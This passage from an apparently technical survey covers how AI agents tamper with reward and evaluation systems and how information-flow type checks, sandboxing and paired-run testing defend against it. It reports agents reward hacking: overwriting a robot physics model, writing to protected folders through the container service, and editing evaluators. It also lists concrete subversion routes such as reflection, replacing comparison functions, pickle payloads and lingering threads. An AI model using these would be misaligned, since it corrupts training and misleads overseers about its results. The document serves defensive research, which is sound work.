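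Under versions of the three assumptions, either agent's only incentive to affect the feedback is to make it more informative. That is often desirable, but Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user. The career gridworld can illustrate a milder case. When the parents agree, visiting the father and acting on his answer is worth 5.2 on average. If the father's private diary lay on the starting square and contained the same answer, reading it would save two steps and raise the average to 5.4. The agent would read the diary unless both reward functions penalised doing so, even though the learning process would still be uninfluenceable.

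They also propose a combined design in which the agent learns in an uninfluenceable way but is TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process. If the learning starts to go wrong, the user can replace it with a process that always returns the current reward function, and the agent has no incentive to prevent this.

### When the user's own preferences change

Direct learning assumes a fixed Θ⋆. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) instead let the AI's actions change what a person values. In one example, Bob does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The system's first attempt to influence him scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later attempt scores +100 by his new ones. If the system maximises his satisfaction at each moment, influencing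 him becomes optimal once it plans at least three steps ahead.

Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences would prevent this, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in, and it resembles the TI-considering agent's avoidance of the user. Scoring by initial preferences can also reward changing a person's preferences. Derek, for example, longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition turns him into an unhappy poet. Carroll and colleagues count this as an incentive to influence him because every optimal policy changes his preferences, a broader definition than the one in *Agent Incentives*. Using the preferences he would have had without the AI doesn't help, because he would still have wanted to be a poet.

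Their definition of influence has the weakness that the chess example exposed. A policy influences the reward if it changes the probability distribution over sequences of reward functions, compared with a policy of doing nothing. The chess agent swaps its reward functions without changing that distribution, so it would count as having no influence. A constraint based on this definition would also need to include the coin.

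Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious objective accepts a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they could come to have. For Bob, the only policy that meets this condition is doing nothing.

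## Type systems for reward programs

When the reward function is a fixed program, a compiler can check its text once, before the agent submits anything. If the program passes, a theorem guarantees noninterference for every run, so nobody has to reason separately about each strategy the agent might follow. The check is like ordinary type checking, which stops a programmer from dividing a number by a word, except that each type records who may have influenced a value.

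### Denning's lattice

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) describes the structure such labels need. The model has a finite set of labels, a relation listing the permitted flows between them, and an operator ⊔ that gives the label of anything computed from two values. Most of the other requirements follow from consistency. If data may flow from a to b and from b to c, banning flows from a to c is pointless, because a program can copy the data through b. A combined value also needs the lowest label that is at least as high as the label of each input. Labels that meet these requirements form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a lowest label above both. If trusted is below untrusted, a combined value is trusted only if all its inputs are.

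Denning also distinguished explicit flows, which copy data, as in b := a, from implicit flows, in which data determines which statements run. Suppose b is not 0, and a program runs "if a = 0 then b := 0". Afterwards b is 0 exactly when a is, so whoever controls a has influenced b without the program ever copying a, even in a run that skips the assignment.

Denning proposed having the compiler check for both kinds of flow, but gave only informal arguments that the check was sound. Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996), in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, restated the check as a type system and proved that every program that passes it satisfies a form of noninterference.

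### The rules

The checker gives an expression the label untrusted if it contains any untrusted variable, and trusted otherwise. It also keeps a label for the current branch, called the program-counter label or pc, which starts as trusted. The rules for commands are:

- Assignment: x := e passes if label(e) ⊔ pc ≤ label(x).
- Branching: "if e then c₁ else c₂" passes if c₁ and c₂ both pass with the branch label pc ⊔ label(e). After the branch, pc returns to its earlier value.
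- Looping: "while e do c" passes if c passes with the branch label pc ⊔ label(e).
- Sequencing: "c₁; c₂" passes if c₁ and c₂ each pass with the same pc.

A program can therefore change a trusted variable only when trusted data alone determines both the new value and whether the assignment runs.

This form of the rules follows Sabelfeld and Myers's *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (2003). Volpano and colleagues give each command a type instead of using a pc. The type sets a minimum label for the variables the command assigns to, and the two systems accept the same programs. A compiler can infer most labels from a few that the programmer writes. Smith notes in *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* that this inference is efficient when the labels form a lattice but NP-complete for arbitrary orderings.

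### A reward program, line by line

Suppose a confined process has run the coding agent's program on ten hidden tests and returned ten outputs. The invented reward program below contains mistakes in two lines. Its trusted variables are `expected` (the ten right answers), `threshold` (the pass mark), the counter `i` and `reward`. Its untrusted variables are `output`, `passed`, `size` (the number of lines in the submitted patch) and `suggested` (a pass mark from a settings file in the agent's workspace).

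| Line | Program text | Label of the branch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | threshold := 7 | trusted | Accepted |
| 2 | passed := 0 | trusted | Accepted, since trusted data may flow to an untrusted variable |
| 3 | i := 0 | trusted | Accepted |
| 4 | while i < 10 do lines 5 and 6 | trusted | The condition is trusted, so pc stays trusted |
| 5 | if output[i] = expected[i] then passed := passed + 1 | untrusted | Accepted, since passed is untrusted |
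| 6 | i := i + 1 | trusted | Accepted |
| 7 | threshold := suggested | trusted | Rejected: explicit flow |
| 8 | if size > 500 then threshold := 5 | untrusted | Rejected: implicit flow |
| 9 | if passed ≥ threshold then reward := 1 else reward := 0 | untrusted | Rejected: implicit flow |

Line 7 lets the agent choose its own pass mark. Line 8 is an easier mistake to make, because a designer might think long repairs are harder and deserve a lower pass mark. An agent could then pad its patch with blank lines and need only five passes instead of seven. Line 8 assigns only the constant 5, so a search for places where agent data reaches the threshold would miss it.

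The designer can delete lines 7 and 8. Line 9 has to stay, because the reward is supposed to depend on the outputs. Labelling the reward untrusted would make line 9 pass, but then the checker would also accept "reward := suggested", which lets the agent write its own score. The designer therefore has to endorse some untrusted value.

The check catches different mistakes depending on where the designer puts the endorsement. If the designer endorses the ten outputs on arrival, `passed` can be trusted too, so line 9 passes the check while lines 7 and 8 still fail. If the designer instead labels `threshold` and `reward` untrusted and endorses the reward at the end, all nine lines pass, including the mistaken ones. Both versions cross from untrusted to trusted in one place, but the check offers no protection in the second.

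### The soundness theorem

The theorem of Volpano and colleagues applies to any program c that passes the check and any label τ in the lattice. If two starting memories agree on every variable labelled τ or lower, and c finishes from both, then the two final memories also agree on those variables.

The proof follows the two runs step by step and uses two lemmas. The first, Simple Security, is that a trusted expression contains only trusted variables, so it has the same value in both runs. Assignments to trusted variables therefore store the same value in both runs, and both runs take the same branch at a trusted condition. The second lemma, Confinement, is that a command that type-checks in an untrusted branch assigns only to untrusted variables. The runs may therefore take different branches at an untrusted condition, but neither branch changes a trusted variable.

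This theorem does not hold if the language allows endorsement. Volpano and colleagues discuss an endorsement operator called "trust", from earlier work by Palsberg and Ørbæk, and conclude that it is hard to say what the check guarantees once the language includes this operator.

A reward program can avoid the operator by using a third label, because the theorem holds for any lattice. Let trusted ≤ submitted ≤ untrusted, and let output, size, passed and reward have the label submitted. Line 9 now passes without any endorsement. Line 7 and the line "reward := suggested" both fail because suggested is untrusted, and line 8 fails because submitted data may not change a trusted threshold.

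Applying the theorem twice gives something close to the two properties stated earlier:

- With τ = submitted, two runs with the same trusted and submitted inputs produce the same reward, whatever else the agent left in its workspace. This is Property B for this program.
- With τ = trusted, the threshold and the expected answers end up the same for every submission. This is the part of Property A that concerns the program's own variables.

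Endorsing the outputs as fully trusted would have given only the first guarantee. The checker would then accept "if output[0] = 3 then threshold := 5", because it would no longer distinguish the agent's outputs from the designer's constants. The system still endorses outputs, but it now does so in the collector, which determines what gets the label "submitted".

The check still accepts a badly designed reward, such as one with a threshold of 0. Sabelfeld and Myers point out that a program can damage the integrity of its data by computing incorrectly, even without an attacker, so full integrity requires a proof that the program is correct.

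### What the theorem assumes

Volpano and colleagues prove the theorem for a very small language. Its only values are integers, its expressions have no side effects, and all input and output happen through variables. They say arrays are fairly easy to add, but other common features break the proof.

The theorem is termination-insensitive, so the check accepts loops such as `while output[0] > 0 do skip`. The agent can prevent a score by making `output[0]` positive, which causes this loop to run forever.

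The language must also be deterministic, so it cannot include a random-number generator. The theorem still holds for randomly chosen tests if the designer draws a seed beforehand and passes it in as a trusted input.

Exceptions create branches that the program text does not show. Suppose the threshold starts at 0, and the program divides by output[0] just before it sets the threshold to 7. If output[0] is 0, the division raises an exception, and a handler that lets the program continue would leave the threshold at 0. Smith gives a Java program that leaks a whole secret this way, one bit at a time. Jif, a version of Java with information-flow types, forbids a low assignment after a command that might fail on high data. In Flow Caml, a functional language, an array index out of range stops the program. That would protect the threshold, but the agent could still cause an episode to go unscored.

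Threads that share memory can leak information even if each thread satisfies the typing rules on its own. In an example that Smith takes from earlier work with Volpano, three threads together copy a secret into a public variable. The first reads one bit of the secret and uses it to decide which of the other two goes first. One sets the matching public bit and the other clears it, so the order of their writes determines the bit's final value. If the labels track integrity instead of secrecy, the same program copies the agent's number into a trusted variable.

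Finally, the machine has to run the program as written. Denning mentions compilers that don't check array bounds, so that a write to one variable can change another, and hardware faults that corrupt a program after it has passed the check.

### Labels attached at run time

Many recent systems for AI agents label data at run time. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues describe one such system, Fides, which guards against prompt injection. Its labels, like those of the LLMbda calculus, have an integrity part and a secrecy part. When two values are combined, the result takes the more restrictive mark in each part. A score computed from trusted, secret answers and an untrusted, public submission would therefore be untrusted and secret, so it would need both endorsement and declassification.

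Fides labels every message and tool result, and checks the labels before the agent takes a consequential action such as sending money. It tracks direct flows of data but not flows through decisions, so it guarantees a weaker property than noninterference. Costa and colleagues call full noninterference too restrictive for agents. The weaker property is reasonable for agents, since tracking direct flows stops most practical prompt injections, but it would be useless for the reward program above. Line 9 assigns the constant 1 or 0, and constants are trusted, so the reward would be labeled trusted although the agent's outputs determine it completely.

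Run-time labels can also record the current branch, as pc does, but Denning reports a program by Jeffrey Fenton that defeats the simple version of this. Here it is with a claim, supplied by the agent, that is either 1 or 0:

flag := 0; reward := 0; if claim = 0 then flag := 1; if flag = 0 then reward := 1

| Claim | After the first branch | After the second branch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skipped, so flag is 0 and trusted | Taken, so reward is 1 and trusted |
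| 0 | Taken, so flag is 1 and untrusted | Skipped, so reward is 0 and trusted |

The reward always equals the claim, and its label is always trusted. Labels change only when an assignment runs, but here the claim affects the reward through assignments that don't run. A static checker examines both branches whether or not they run. It rejects the first branch if flag is trusted and the second if flag is untrusted.

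Checking fixed labels at run time would also stop Fenton's program, but it would do so by aborting some runs. Denning notes that a program can leak secrets through the record of its aborted operations. In a reward process, the agent could influence whether the scorer aborts.

Another repair is to keep the branch label untrusted for the rest of the run once the program branches on untrusted data. In the reward program, the first comparison in line 5 would then make the counter i untrusted at line 6, and everything computed afterwards would be untrusted too. Sabelfeld and Myers call this label creep and say it makes run-time labelling too restrictive to be generally useful. A static checker can safely reset pc after line 5, because the program reaches line 6 whichever way the comparison goes.

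Costa and colleagues measured how much label creep hinders an agent. A language model's reply can depend on anything in its context, so one untrusted email makes every later decision untrusted. They tested GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Set-up | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
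|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent, label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides, label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Fides recovers some of the loss by storing untrusted results in variables that the planning model can pass on without reading. With the reasoning model o1, it completed 16% more tasks on average than the basic agent with checks. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated agent systems that differed in size, in how they were connected and in which agents they contained. Some designs lost less than others, but design alone could not fully prevent the loss.

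*Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affect each tool call and drops the labels of the rest. On an agent built on the small model Qwen3-8B, this removed 50.0% of the label creep with an episode miss rate of 3.9%, and an integrity policy blocked all 34 attack calls. That may be good enough for an email assistant, but it is riskier for a reward, because training would reinforce whatever behaviour produced misses that increased the reward.

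Reward code is easier to check statically than an agent because its author can finish it before the submission arrives. An agent normally picks its next step after seeing the last result, so a static checker has no complete program to read. *SPA* (2026) partly solves this by having agents write a plan first. It then goes through the plan in order with a branch label. If a step sends data to a second, isolated language model, the model's answer inherits the labels of everything it read. The same rule would suit a reward program that uses a language model as a judge, whose verdict on a submission should carry the submission's label.

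### Separating the learner from its environment

Some type systems restrict what each part of a program may do, without labelling data. Dal Lago, Gavazzo and Ghyselen (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning, Effect Handlers, and the State Monad*, apply this idea to reinforcement learning. They divide a program into an environment, a learner that contains the learning algorithm, and user code that connects the two through four operations:

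- choice asks the learner for an action;
- do carries out an action in the environment;
- observe reads a result from the environment;
- reward gives the learner a number.

An effect handler defines what an operation does. It works like an exception handler that can also resume the code it interrupted. In the paper's main example, a gambler plays six slot machines for 500 rounds. In each round, the user code calls `choice`, passes the action to `do`, reads the winnings with `observe` and passes them to `reward`. A programmer can replace the learning algorithm by loading a different handler, without changing the machines or the user code.

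Each handler's type lists the operations it handles and those it may perform. The learner's handler handles `choice` and `reward`. It may perform only the operations of a small interface that gives it abstract observations and the available actions, so it cannot call `do` or `observe` directly. The environment's handler cannot call `choice`. Dal Lago and colleagues prove that a well-typed program keeps its type as it runs and never gets stuck on an unhandled operation.

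This rules out one kind of tampering, in which the code of the learning algorithm reaches into the environment or the user code and changes how they compute the reward. It falls well short of reward integrity, for several reasons:

- The types record which operations a program performs but not where its numbers came from. If an action makes a slot machine display false winnings, observe returns them as an ordinary number and the user code passes them on. This is reward-input tampering, and the program is well typed.
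- User code can call reward with any number, including a constant.
- The learner's handler decides what reward does and owns the memory that holds the result. It can ignore the number or store a different one.
- Nothing forces one reward per choice. Dal Lago and colleagues sketch a type system that would enforce the order choice, do, reward, but they have not worked it out for handlers. They also leave to future work the polymorphic types that would stop the learner from inspecting concrete actions and observations.

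Labels and effects may work well together. *Giving Semantics to Program-Counter Labels via Secure Effects* (2020) explains the branch label in terms of the effects a program may have, and uses this to derive a new way to prove noninterference. In a combined system, the `reward` operation could carry the label `submitted`, and the checker would reject any call to it that depended on untrusted data. Whatever `observe` returns from the environment would still need correct labels.

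### Why Python resists typing

Reward code for language models is often ordinary Python, which violates the theorem's assumptions in ways a checker cannot easily detect. Python allows type annotations, but the interpreter does not enforce them.

Reflection lets a program refer to its own parts by names it computes as it runs. The call `setattr(settings, name, value)` changes whichever setting the string in `name` identifies. If that string comes from the submission, the agent chooses whether the line changes a log message or the pass mark. A checker would have to treat the line as one that might change any setting, and would therefore reject much harmless code. Submitted code can also use reflection to inspect the call stack and read its caller's variables, which may include the expected answers.

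A Python program can also replace its own code while it runs. Submitted code in the same process can assign a new function to an existing name, such as that of the library function that compares two decimal numbers. The text of the reward program stays the same, but the program now calls the agent's function. The comparison in line 5 is also unsafe. Python normally evaluates output == expected by calling a comparison method that belongs to the object on the left, so the agent can return an object whose method always returns true.

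Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can run code when loaded. A pickle file can name functions for Python to call, so the agent's code runs before the loaded value can receive a label.

The remaining obstacle is that submitted code may run inside the scorer's process, where it can start a thread that outlives the test or call compiled code that writes directly to memory. Label rules for the scorer's source code cannot constrain either action, because neither appears in that source code.

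A language for reward programs that kept the theorem would have to leave out most of this.

| Feature to exclude | What the agent could do with it | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Calling or importing submitted code | Run its own code as part of the scorer | Plain numbers, strings and lists, with built-in comparison |
| Names computed at run time | Choose which variable a line changes | Names fixed in the program text |
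| Reassigning functions | Replace a comparison | Functions fixed before the run |
| Loaders that can execute content | Run code before the check begins | A parser that builds only plain data |
| Exceptions that other code can catch | Skip a trusted assignment | A defined result for every operation, such as a failed test |
| Loops with an untrusted condition | Prevent the program from finishing | Loops with a trusted limit |
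| Threads and shared memory | Influence the order of writes | One thread in its own process |
| Direct access to files, clocks and random numbers | Change an input that has no label | Labelled inputs fixed before the run |

Limiting the loops also ensures that both runs finish, as the theorem assumes, as long as the machine has enough time and memory.

Programming in such a language would be tedious. Jif and Flow Caml are mature, but Smith wrote that information-flow analysis had had little practical impact despite a great deal of research. One of the larger programs Smith mentions, a card game protocol in Jif, has about 4,500 lines and needed several declassifications. Smith considers stopping malicious software much harder than helping honest programmers avoid mistakes. Reward code falls under the easier problem, because its author wants it to be secure. The malicious program, if there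 is one, is the submission, which does not need to be type-checked.

A designer could therefore keep Python for running the tests and write only the final scoring in the restricted language. The nine-line program is about the right size for this. Its guarantee would cover only what happens after plain data arrives from the test process, so it would still depend on that process being confined.

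## Checking real training and evaluation systems

A type checker can cover the last few lines of a reward program, but most of the reward process happens elsewhere. Scripts start containers and copy files, several processes share a machine, and a collector passes the submission to the scorer. No type system covers all of this, but engineers can check a simplified model of the process, search a task's configuration for routes of influence, record what happens in each run, or compare pairs of runs.

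### A life-cycle model in TLA+

Zheng and colleagues combine modelling, searching and recording in BenchShield, a tool they described in September 2026. It treats every evaluation as the same sequence of phases: set-up, the agent's work, handoff of the submission, scoring, collection of the reward, and release of logs and feedback. The researchers wrote this sequence in TLA+, a language for describing a system as states and transitions. A program called TLC checks whether any reachable state of such a model breaks a given rule, provided there are finitely many reachable states.

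The rules are the six structural conditions outlined earlier. A seventh condition, semantic adequacy, is that passing the scorer means what the designers intended. The model can't enforce this condition, so it only records that somebody has to review it. Most of the seven correspond to a condition on the protected items.

| BenchShield's condition | What it requires | Corresponding condition on a reward process |
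|---|---|---|
| Observation | Hidden material stays hidden from the agent | Secrecy of the hidden items |
| Authority | The agent never controls anything that belongs to the scoring side | Integrity of the reward code and the privileged inputs |
| Handoff | The agent's work enters scoring only as a declared submission | One declared route |
| Reward provenance | The reward comes from the trusted scorer's output | Integrity of the stored score |
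| Failure handling | Crashes, timeouts and malformed outputs never count as success | None |
| Release and reset | Logs and feedback reveal nothing protected, and nothing carries over from earlier runs | Secrecy between submissions, and a clean starting state |
| Semantic adequacy | An accepted result means what the designers intended | None, since this is where reward gaming belongs |

TLC confirmed that safe configurations of the model never reach a bad state and that an honest agent can still finish. When Zheng and colleagues switched on a vulnerability, TLC produced a counterexample, a sequence of steps ending in a violation.

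These results apply to the model, which leaves out individual system calls and network packets and treats a submission as a single object. They do not establish whether a real container keeps the agent out of a folder, which requires evidence from the container.

### Tracing influence through a task's files

Before an agent runs, BenchShield reads the task's files and settings and builds a graph of what each component could do to the others. It then uses taint analysis to trace four kinds of influence through the graph: agent control, protected information, failures, and state left over from earlier runs.

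In the coding example, the agent can write to the shared build cache, which the scorer reads. The analysis would mark the cache as agent-controlled and follow the mark into the scorer. The cache isn't part of the declared submission, so this route violates the handoff condition. The analysis also tracks phases, so it would find no such route if a script wiped the cache after the agent stopped and before scoring began.

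Some links are hard for a parser to find, such as a set-up file that happens to contain an answer, so language models also inspect the files. The models may add links to the graph but not delete them, so a mistaken model can cause a false alarm but can't hide a route the parser found. The parser and the models could still both miss a link, so a clean result is weaker than a successful type check, which comes with a theorem.

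To test the analysis, the researchers selected 456 runs for labelling by hand from more than 31,000 public agent runs on three benchmarks. Of these 456, 314 (69%) contained reward hacking. Because the researchers needed runs with complete records and included exploits that somebody had deliberately elicited, this figure doesn't estimate how often agents cheat.

Many of the exploits were chains. An agent might first gain control of a file that the scoring side trusts, and the collector might then read the reward from it. This combination of authority followed by provenance was the most common, with 24 cases. In another 21 cases, control of trusted state led to a failure that counted as a pass. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, after the agent had done some legitimate work, so checking only the start of a run would miss most first attempts.

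The comparison was with BenchJack, an automated auditor that Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* BenchJack guides a coding agent through a list of eight common kinds of flaw and found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. Both tools read the same task files five times, and the table pools the results.

| Benchmark | Complete chains, BenchJack | Complete chains, BenchShield | Exact channel, BenchJack | Exact channel, BenchShield |
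|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 25% | 88% | 27% | 67% |
| ClawsBench | 94% | 100% | 56% | 78% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 23% | 77% | 16% | 43% |

A tool gets credit for a complete chain if it reports every condition that the exploit broke. Naming the exact channel is harder, and BenchShield missed more than half of the channels on Terminal-Bench 3, the most varied of the three benchmarks. Five attempts find more than one does. A single attempt on that benchmark recovered 66% of the chains on average.

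The comparison probably favors BenchShield somewhat. The researchers scored the tools on BenchShield's own seven conditions, so they had to translate BenchJack's findings into those terms, and they switched off the stage in which BenchJack builds and tests working exploits. The ClawsBench figures are weak evidence about either tool, because ClawsBench's twelve tasks are variants of one environment.

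### Evidence from a run

A task can be vulnerable even if a particular agent solves it honestly. In the billing task, for example, only one of the two agents copied the labels. BenchShield therefore records each run and gives one of four verdicts:

- Checked: the run satisfied every check that applied.
- VectorExposed: the task has an exploitable route, but nothing indicates that the agent used it.
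- AgentViolation: the evidence shows that the agent used a forbidden route or tried to.
- Inconclusive: evidence is missing or contradictory.

The researchers tested the verdicts on 60 tasks where what the agent had done could not be determined from the files alone. For each task, they tried to run the reference solution, an honest attempt by a live agent, and a replay of a known exploit. Some combinations of task and run type would not run, which left 144 cases.

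BenchShield reached a verdict in 126 of them (87.5%), and 121 of those verdicts were right, which gives the reported accuracy of 96%. If abstentions count as failures, accuracy is 84%. It wrongly flagged three honest runs and classed two exploits as exposure only, but it never marked an exploit as Checked. That last result matters most for training, because wrongly flagging an honest run wastes an episode, while marking an exploit as Checked reinforces the exploit. All the exploits were replays from the labelled collection, so performance on new kinds of attack could be worse.

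Transcripts alone gave much worse results, though they were tested on a separate sample, so the two accuracy figures can't be compared directly. A language model was given the task, the agent's transcript and the outcome, and had to decide whether the agent had cheated. It was right 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing. It missed 65% of the exploits and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs as cheating. Zheng and colleagues conclude that transcripts carry too little information. But a lack of information would only bring accuracy down to chance, so something in the transcripts may have pushed the model toward wrong answers.

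The recorded evidence has gaps too. BenchShield reconstructs the agent's file edits and commands inside the container from the agent's tool requests, rather than observing them as they happen. When it can't interpret a command, it marks the command as opaque and withholds a clean verdict, but it misses some low-level network connections.

### What isolation removes

Standard sandboxes combine several protections. Zheng and colleagues considered each one separately and asked which exploits in their collection it would have made impossible. The percentages below are shares of the task packages in which an agent had used the given kind of route.

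| Protection, used alone | Effect on exposed task packages |
|---|---|
| Scoring in a separate environment | Removes 82–95% for observation, authority, handoff and provenance; the only protection that removes any for release and reset |
| Hiding the scorer's files until scoring | Achieves most of the same effect for observation |
| Running the agent as an unprivileged user | Removes about half for observation and authority |
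| Making task files read-only | Removes about a third for authority |
| Restricting system calls and privileges | Removes 2% |
| Blocking network access | Removes 2% |

Scoring somewhere else is therefore by far the most valuable step. Blocking the network has little effect, which is perhaps surprising given the downloaded billing labels, but most of the exploits in this collection were local.

None of the protections affected failure handling or semantic adequacy, because both depend on how the scorer interprets a result, and isolation doesn't change that. For example, a scorer that awards full marks when it crashes will still do so in a separate container.

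These figures also depend on the assumption that an agent whose route is blocked would not find another. The agents in the collection used the easiest route, so the real benefit of any one protection could be smaller.

The researchers also added each protection to the TLA+ model and used TLC to check which conditions then held. In several cases the model showed a condition as fully secure although some real exploits would have survived. One reason is that the model sorts resources into a few broad classes, so a mailbox that the agent must search for its task counts as public even if it also contains an answer. The model also can't represent something harmful hidden inside a permitted submission, because it treats the submission as a single object.

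Locking the evaluator has a downside, which Atinafu and Cohen measured. Their agents improved small machine-learning programs for credit risk, image recognition and sentiment. The researchers locked the evaluator by computing the score with a clean copy of its code stored outside the agent's workspace. They protected the test data by blocking any attempt to open it during training. As described earlier, each defence stopped the attack it targeted but did nothing to stop the other.

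Locking the evaluator raised the median running time by roughly 25–31% with ordinary agents. Using both defences added only about 2% with a control agent that changed nothing. The researchers attribute the difference to the ordinary agents' repeated edits, which cause more evaluations and checks. Even a 31% slowdown seems acceptable for a score that agents can't rewrite, though the extra time would add up over a long training run.

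They found that ordinary agents tried to tamper in about half of episodes, but they counted any change to the evaluation script or to how it reported the score as an attempt, which could include innocent edits. The episodes were also split evenly between two agent designs, so one design may have usually edited the script while the other rarely did. The same agents made no recorded attempt to read the test data, but the logging could miss a read by a separate program.

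### Where rules about single runs fall short

BenchShield's structural conditions forbid events, such as the agent writing to a trusted file. Noninterference instead compares what happens when the agent behaves in different ways. Zheng and colleagues describe a task that shows how one criterion can hold when the other doesn't.

The agent had to write a program that generates walking, jumping and running movements for a two-legged robot. The scorer would run the program and check the movements against a physical model of the robot. The submitted program contained a function that rewrote this model, making the robot almost weightless, so that nearly any movement would pass.

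During its own phase, the agent wrote only to its submission and a scratch file. The physical model changed later, when the scorer ran the submission, so a complete log would have attributed the change to the scorer. No structural condition identified the agent as responsible. BenchShield reached the right verdict only because a language model read the submitted code.

A two-run comparison can detect the change without identifying who made it. If the scorer runs an honest submission and then this submission, the robot's physical model differs between the runs, which violates Property A. The tester only has to list the model as a privileged input and compare it at every stage.

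A tool like TLC could make such comparisons inside a formal model, but not directly. *Specification and Verification of Side Channel Declassification* (2009) explains that standard automatic model checkers for software check only properties of single runs. The usual remedy, described earlier, is to combine two copies of the system and check them as one. For BenchShield's model, both copies would start in the same state, the agent would act differently in each, and TLC would search for a point where the protected items differ. If one copy has 10,000 reachable states, the pair could have up to 100 million, so the model would have to stay small. Nobody appears to have published such a check for an evaluation system.

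Zheng and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in BenchShield. Some benchmarks involve several parties with private information, such as a buyer and a seller who each have a secret price. BenchShield treats these parties as one untrusted agent unless the task's author separates them. It doesn't check what Zheng and colleagues call role-private noninterference, which would presumably require that one party's private information not affect what another party sees.

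Its other limits are more practical. Tasks have to run on a particular evaluation platform, and open-ended tasks may not fit the fixed phases. A fault in the platform can also be invisible in the task's files. In one run, an agent without administrator rights found that the service controlling its container accepted requests from inside the container, and used it to write a file into a protected output folder. The scorer rejected the file, so the agent gained nothing. But no analysis of the task's files could have found this route, which would exist in every benchmark on a platform set up the same way.

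### Comparing pairs of runs

Testers can also compare real runs directly. Bounite and Iklassov (2026) do this in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, although the influence they worry about doesn't come from the agent. Security benchmarks record a verdict for each case, such as whether an attack on an agent succeeded. That verdict should depend on the agent, the attack and the defence, not on what Bounite and Iklassov call content-free state, such as a random seed or the order in which a program lists the agent's tools.

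Their requirement, decision noninterference, applies to y(c, n), the verdict on case c when the content-free state is n. For every case c and all states n and n′, y(c, n) and y(c, n′) must have the same probability distribution. In a deterministic system, the two verdicts must be equal.

They measure the size of a violation by its influence:

I(n, n′) = (cases whose verdict differs between n and n′) / (all cases with a verdict in both runs)

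Some verdicts differ between runs even when nothing changes, so the tester also repeats a run with the same state. Only influence above the level measured between these repeated runs is evidence of an effect.

On Agent Security Bench, a set of 400 simulated attacks, repeating a run on the same server gave exactly the same verdicts for all seven open models. But changing Python's hash seed, which affects the order in which Python lists the members of a set, altered up to 17% of one model's verdicts. The benchmark stored the names of the agent's tools in a set, so the seed determined whether the malicious tool came first or last.

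The overall results showed little of this. That model's attack success rate changed by at most 5 percentage points, because some attacks began to succeed while others began to fail. For another model, Gemma-3-27B, changing the seed altered 7% of the verdicts but left the success rate exactly the same. A tester who compares only average scores can therefore miss a large influence, just as comparing average reward functions missed the swap in the chess example.

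Sorting the tools alphabetically made runs agree, but it put the malicious tools first because their names in this benchmark begin with capital letters. In that order, 193 of the 400 attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded, compared with 118 in reverse order. Bounite and Iklassov instead shuffled the tools with a secret key that the evaluator draws at random. The shuffle doesn't depend on the hash seed or the order in which the tools arrive. After this change, a new seed altered no verdicts for any of the seven models. The verdicts still depend on the key, but neither the agent nor the benchmark's users choose it.

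A similar problem affects rewards from a language model acting as judge. In one experiment, researchers showed seven models the same evidence in different orders and asked whether to allow an action. Six of the models each changed their decision on 17% to 91% of the 98 proposals. If an agent can choose how to arrange its submission, it could learn which order gets approval. Asking the judge about three secretly shuffled versions and requiring agreement reduced contradictory decisions to 0–2% of proposals, but the judges then gave no decision on 5–65%.

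The same method can test a reward process for tampering if the tester varies what the agent does and keeps its submission fixed. This adaptation isn't in their paper. For the coding agent, a test could go as follows:

1. Save the starting state, the hidden tests and all random seeds.
2. Replay one list of actions that ends with submission X, and record a fingerprint of every protected item at each phase, along with the stored score.
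3. Restore the starting state and replay a different list that ends with the same submission X. This time the agent might also write to the build cache, leave a process running or fill the disk.
4. Compare the records. A different fingerprint for the reward code or a privileged input violates Property A, and a different score violates Property B.
5. Repeat the original list unchanged to measure the floor.

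Testing Property A fully also requires pairs with different submissions, as the robot example shows. To test secrecy, the tester would instead change the hidden tests and check that the agent's observations stay the same until it submits.

The floor matters because the reported score can differ from the reference score even when the agent has changed nothing. In Atinafu and Cohen's experiments, this happened in 7 of 120 episodes with one model and 4 of 120 with another.

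When scores are random, the difference rate can match the floor even if the state influences the score. Bounite and Iklassov give the example of a case that succeeds with probability 0.5 in one state and 0.6 in another. Two runs in the first state disagree half the time, but so do a run in the first state and a run in the second, since 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. The tester would see no excess over the floor, yet an agent that could choose the state would raise its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.6, and training would reinforce that choice. To detect this, the tester has to run the case many times in each state and compare the success rates.

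### What 300 matching pairs show

Suppose a tester runs 300 random pairs on a deterministic system and finds no differences. If each pair has an independent probability p of revealing a fault, the chance of seeing nothing is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls below 5% once p is larger than

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such pairs would reveal a fault. That rules out faults that appear consistently, such as a cache that the scorer always uses without checking.

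Finding no faults with random test pairs is weak evidence about training, which involves far more episodes. The table assumes that an agent is as likely to encounter a fault in each episode as a random test pair is to reveal it.

| Chance per pair or episode | Chance that 300 pairs miss the fault | Chance that 10,000 episodes hit it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 74% | over 99.9% |
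| 0.01% | 97% | 63% |

A fault that turns up once in a thousand episodes will probably survive the test and will almost certainly appear in training.

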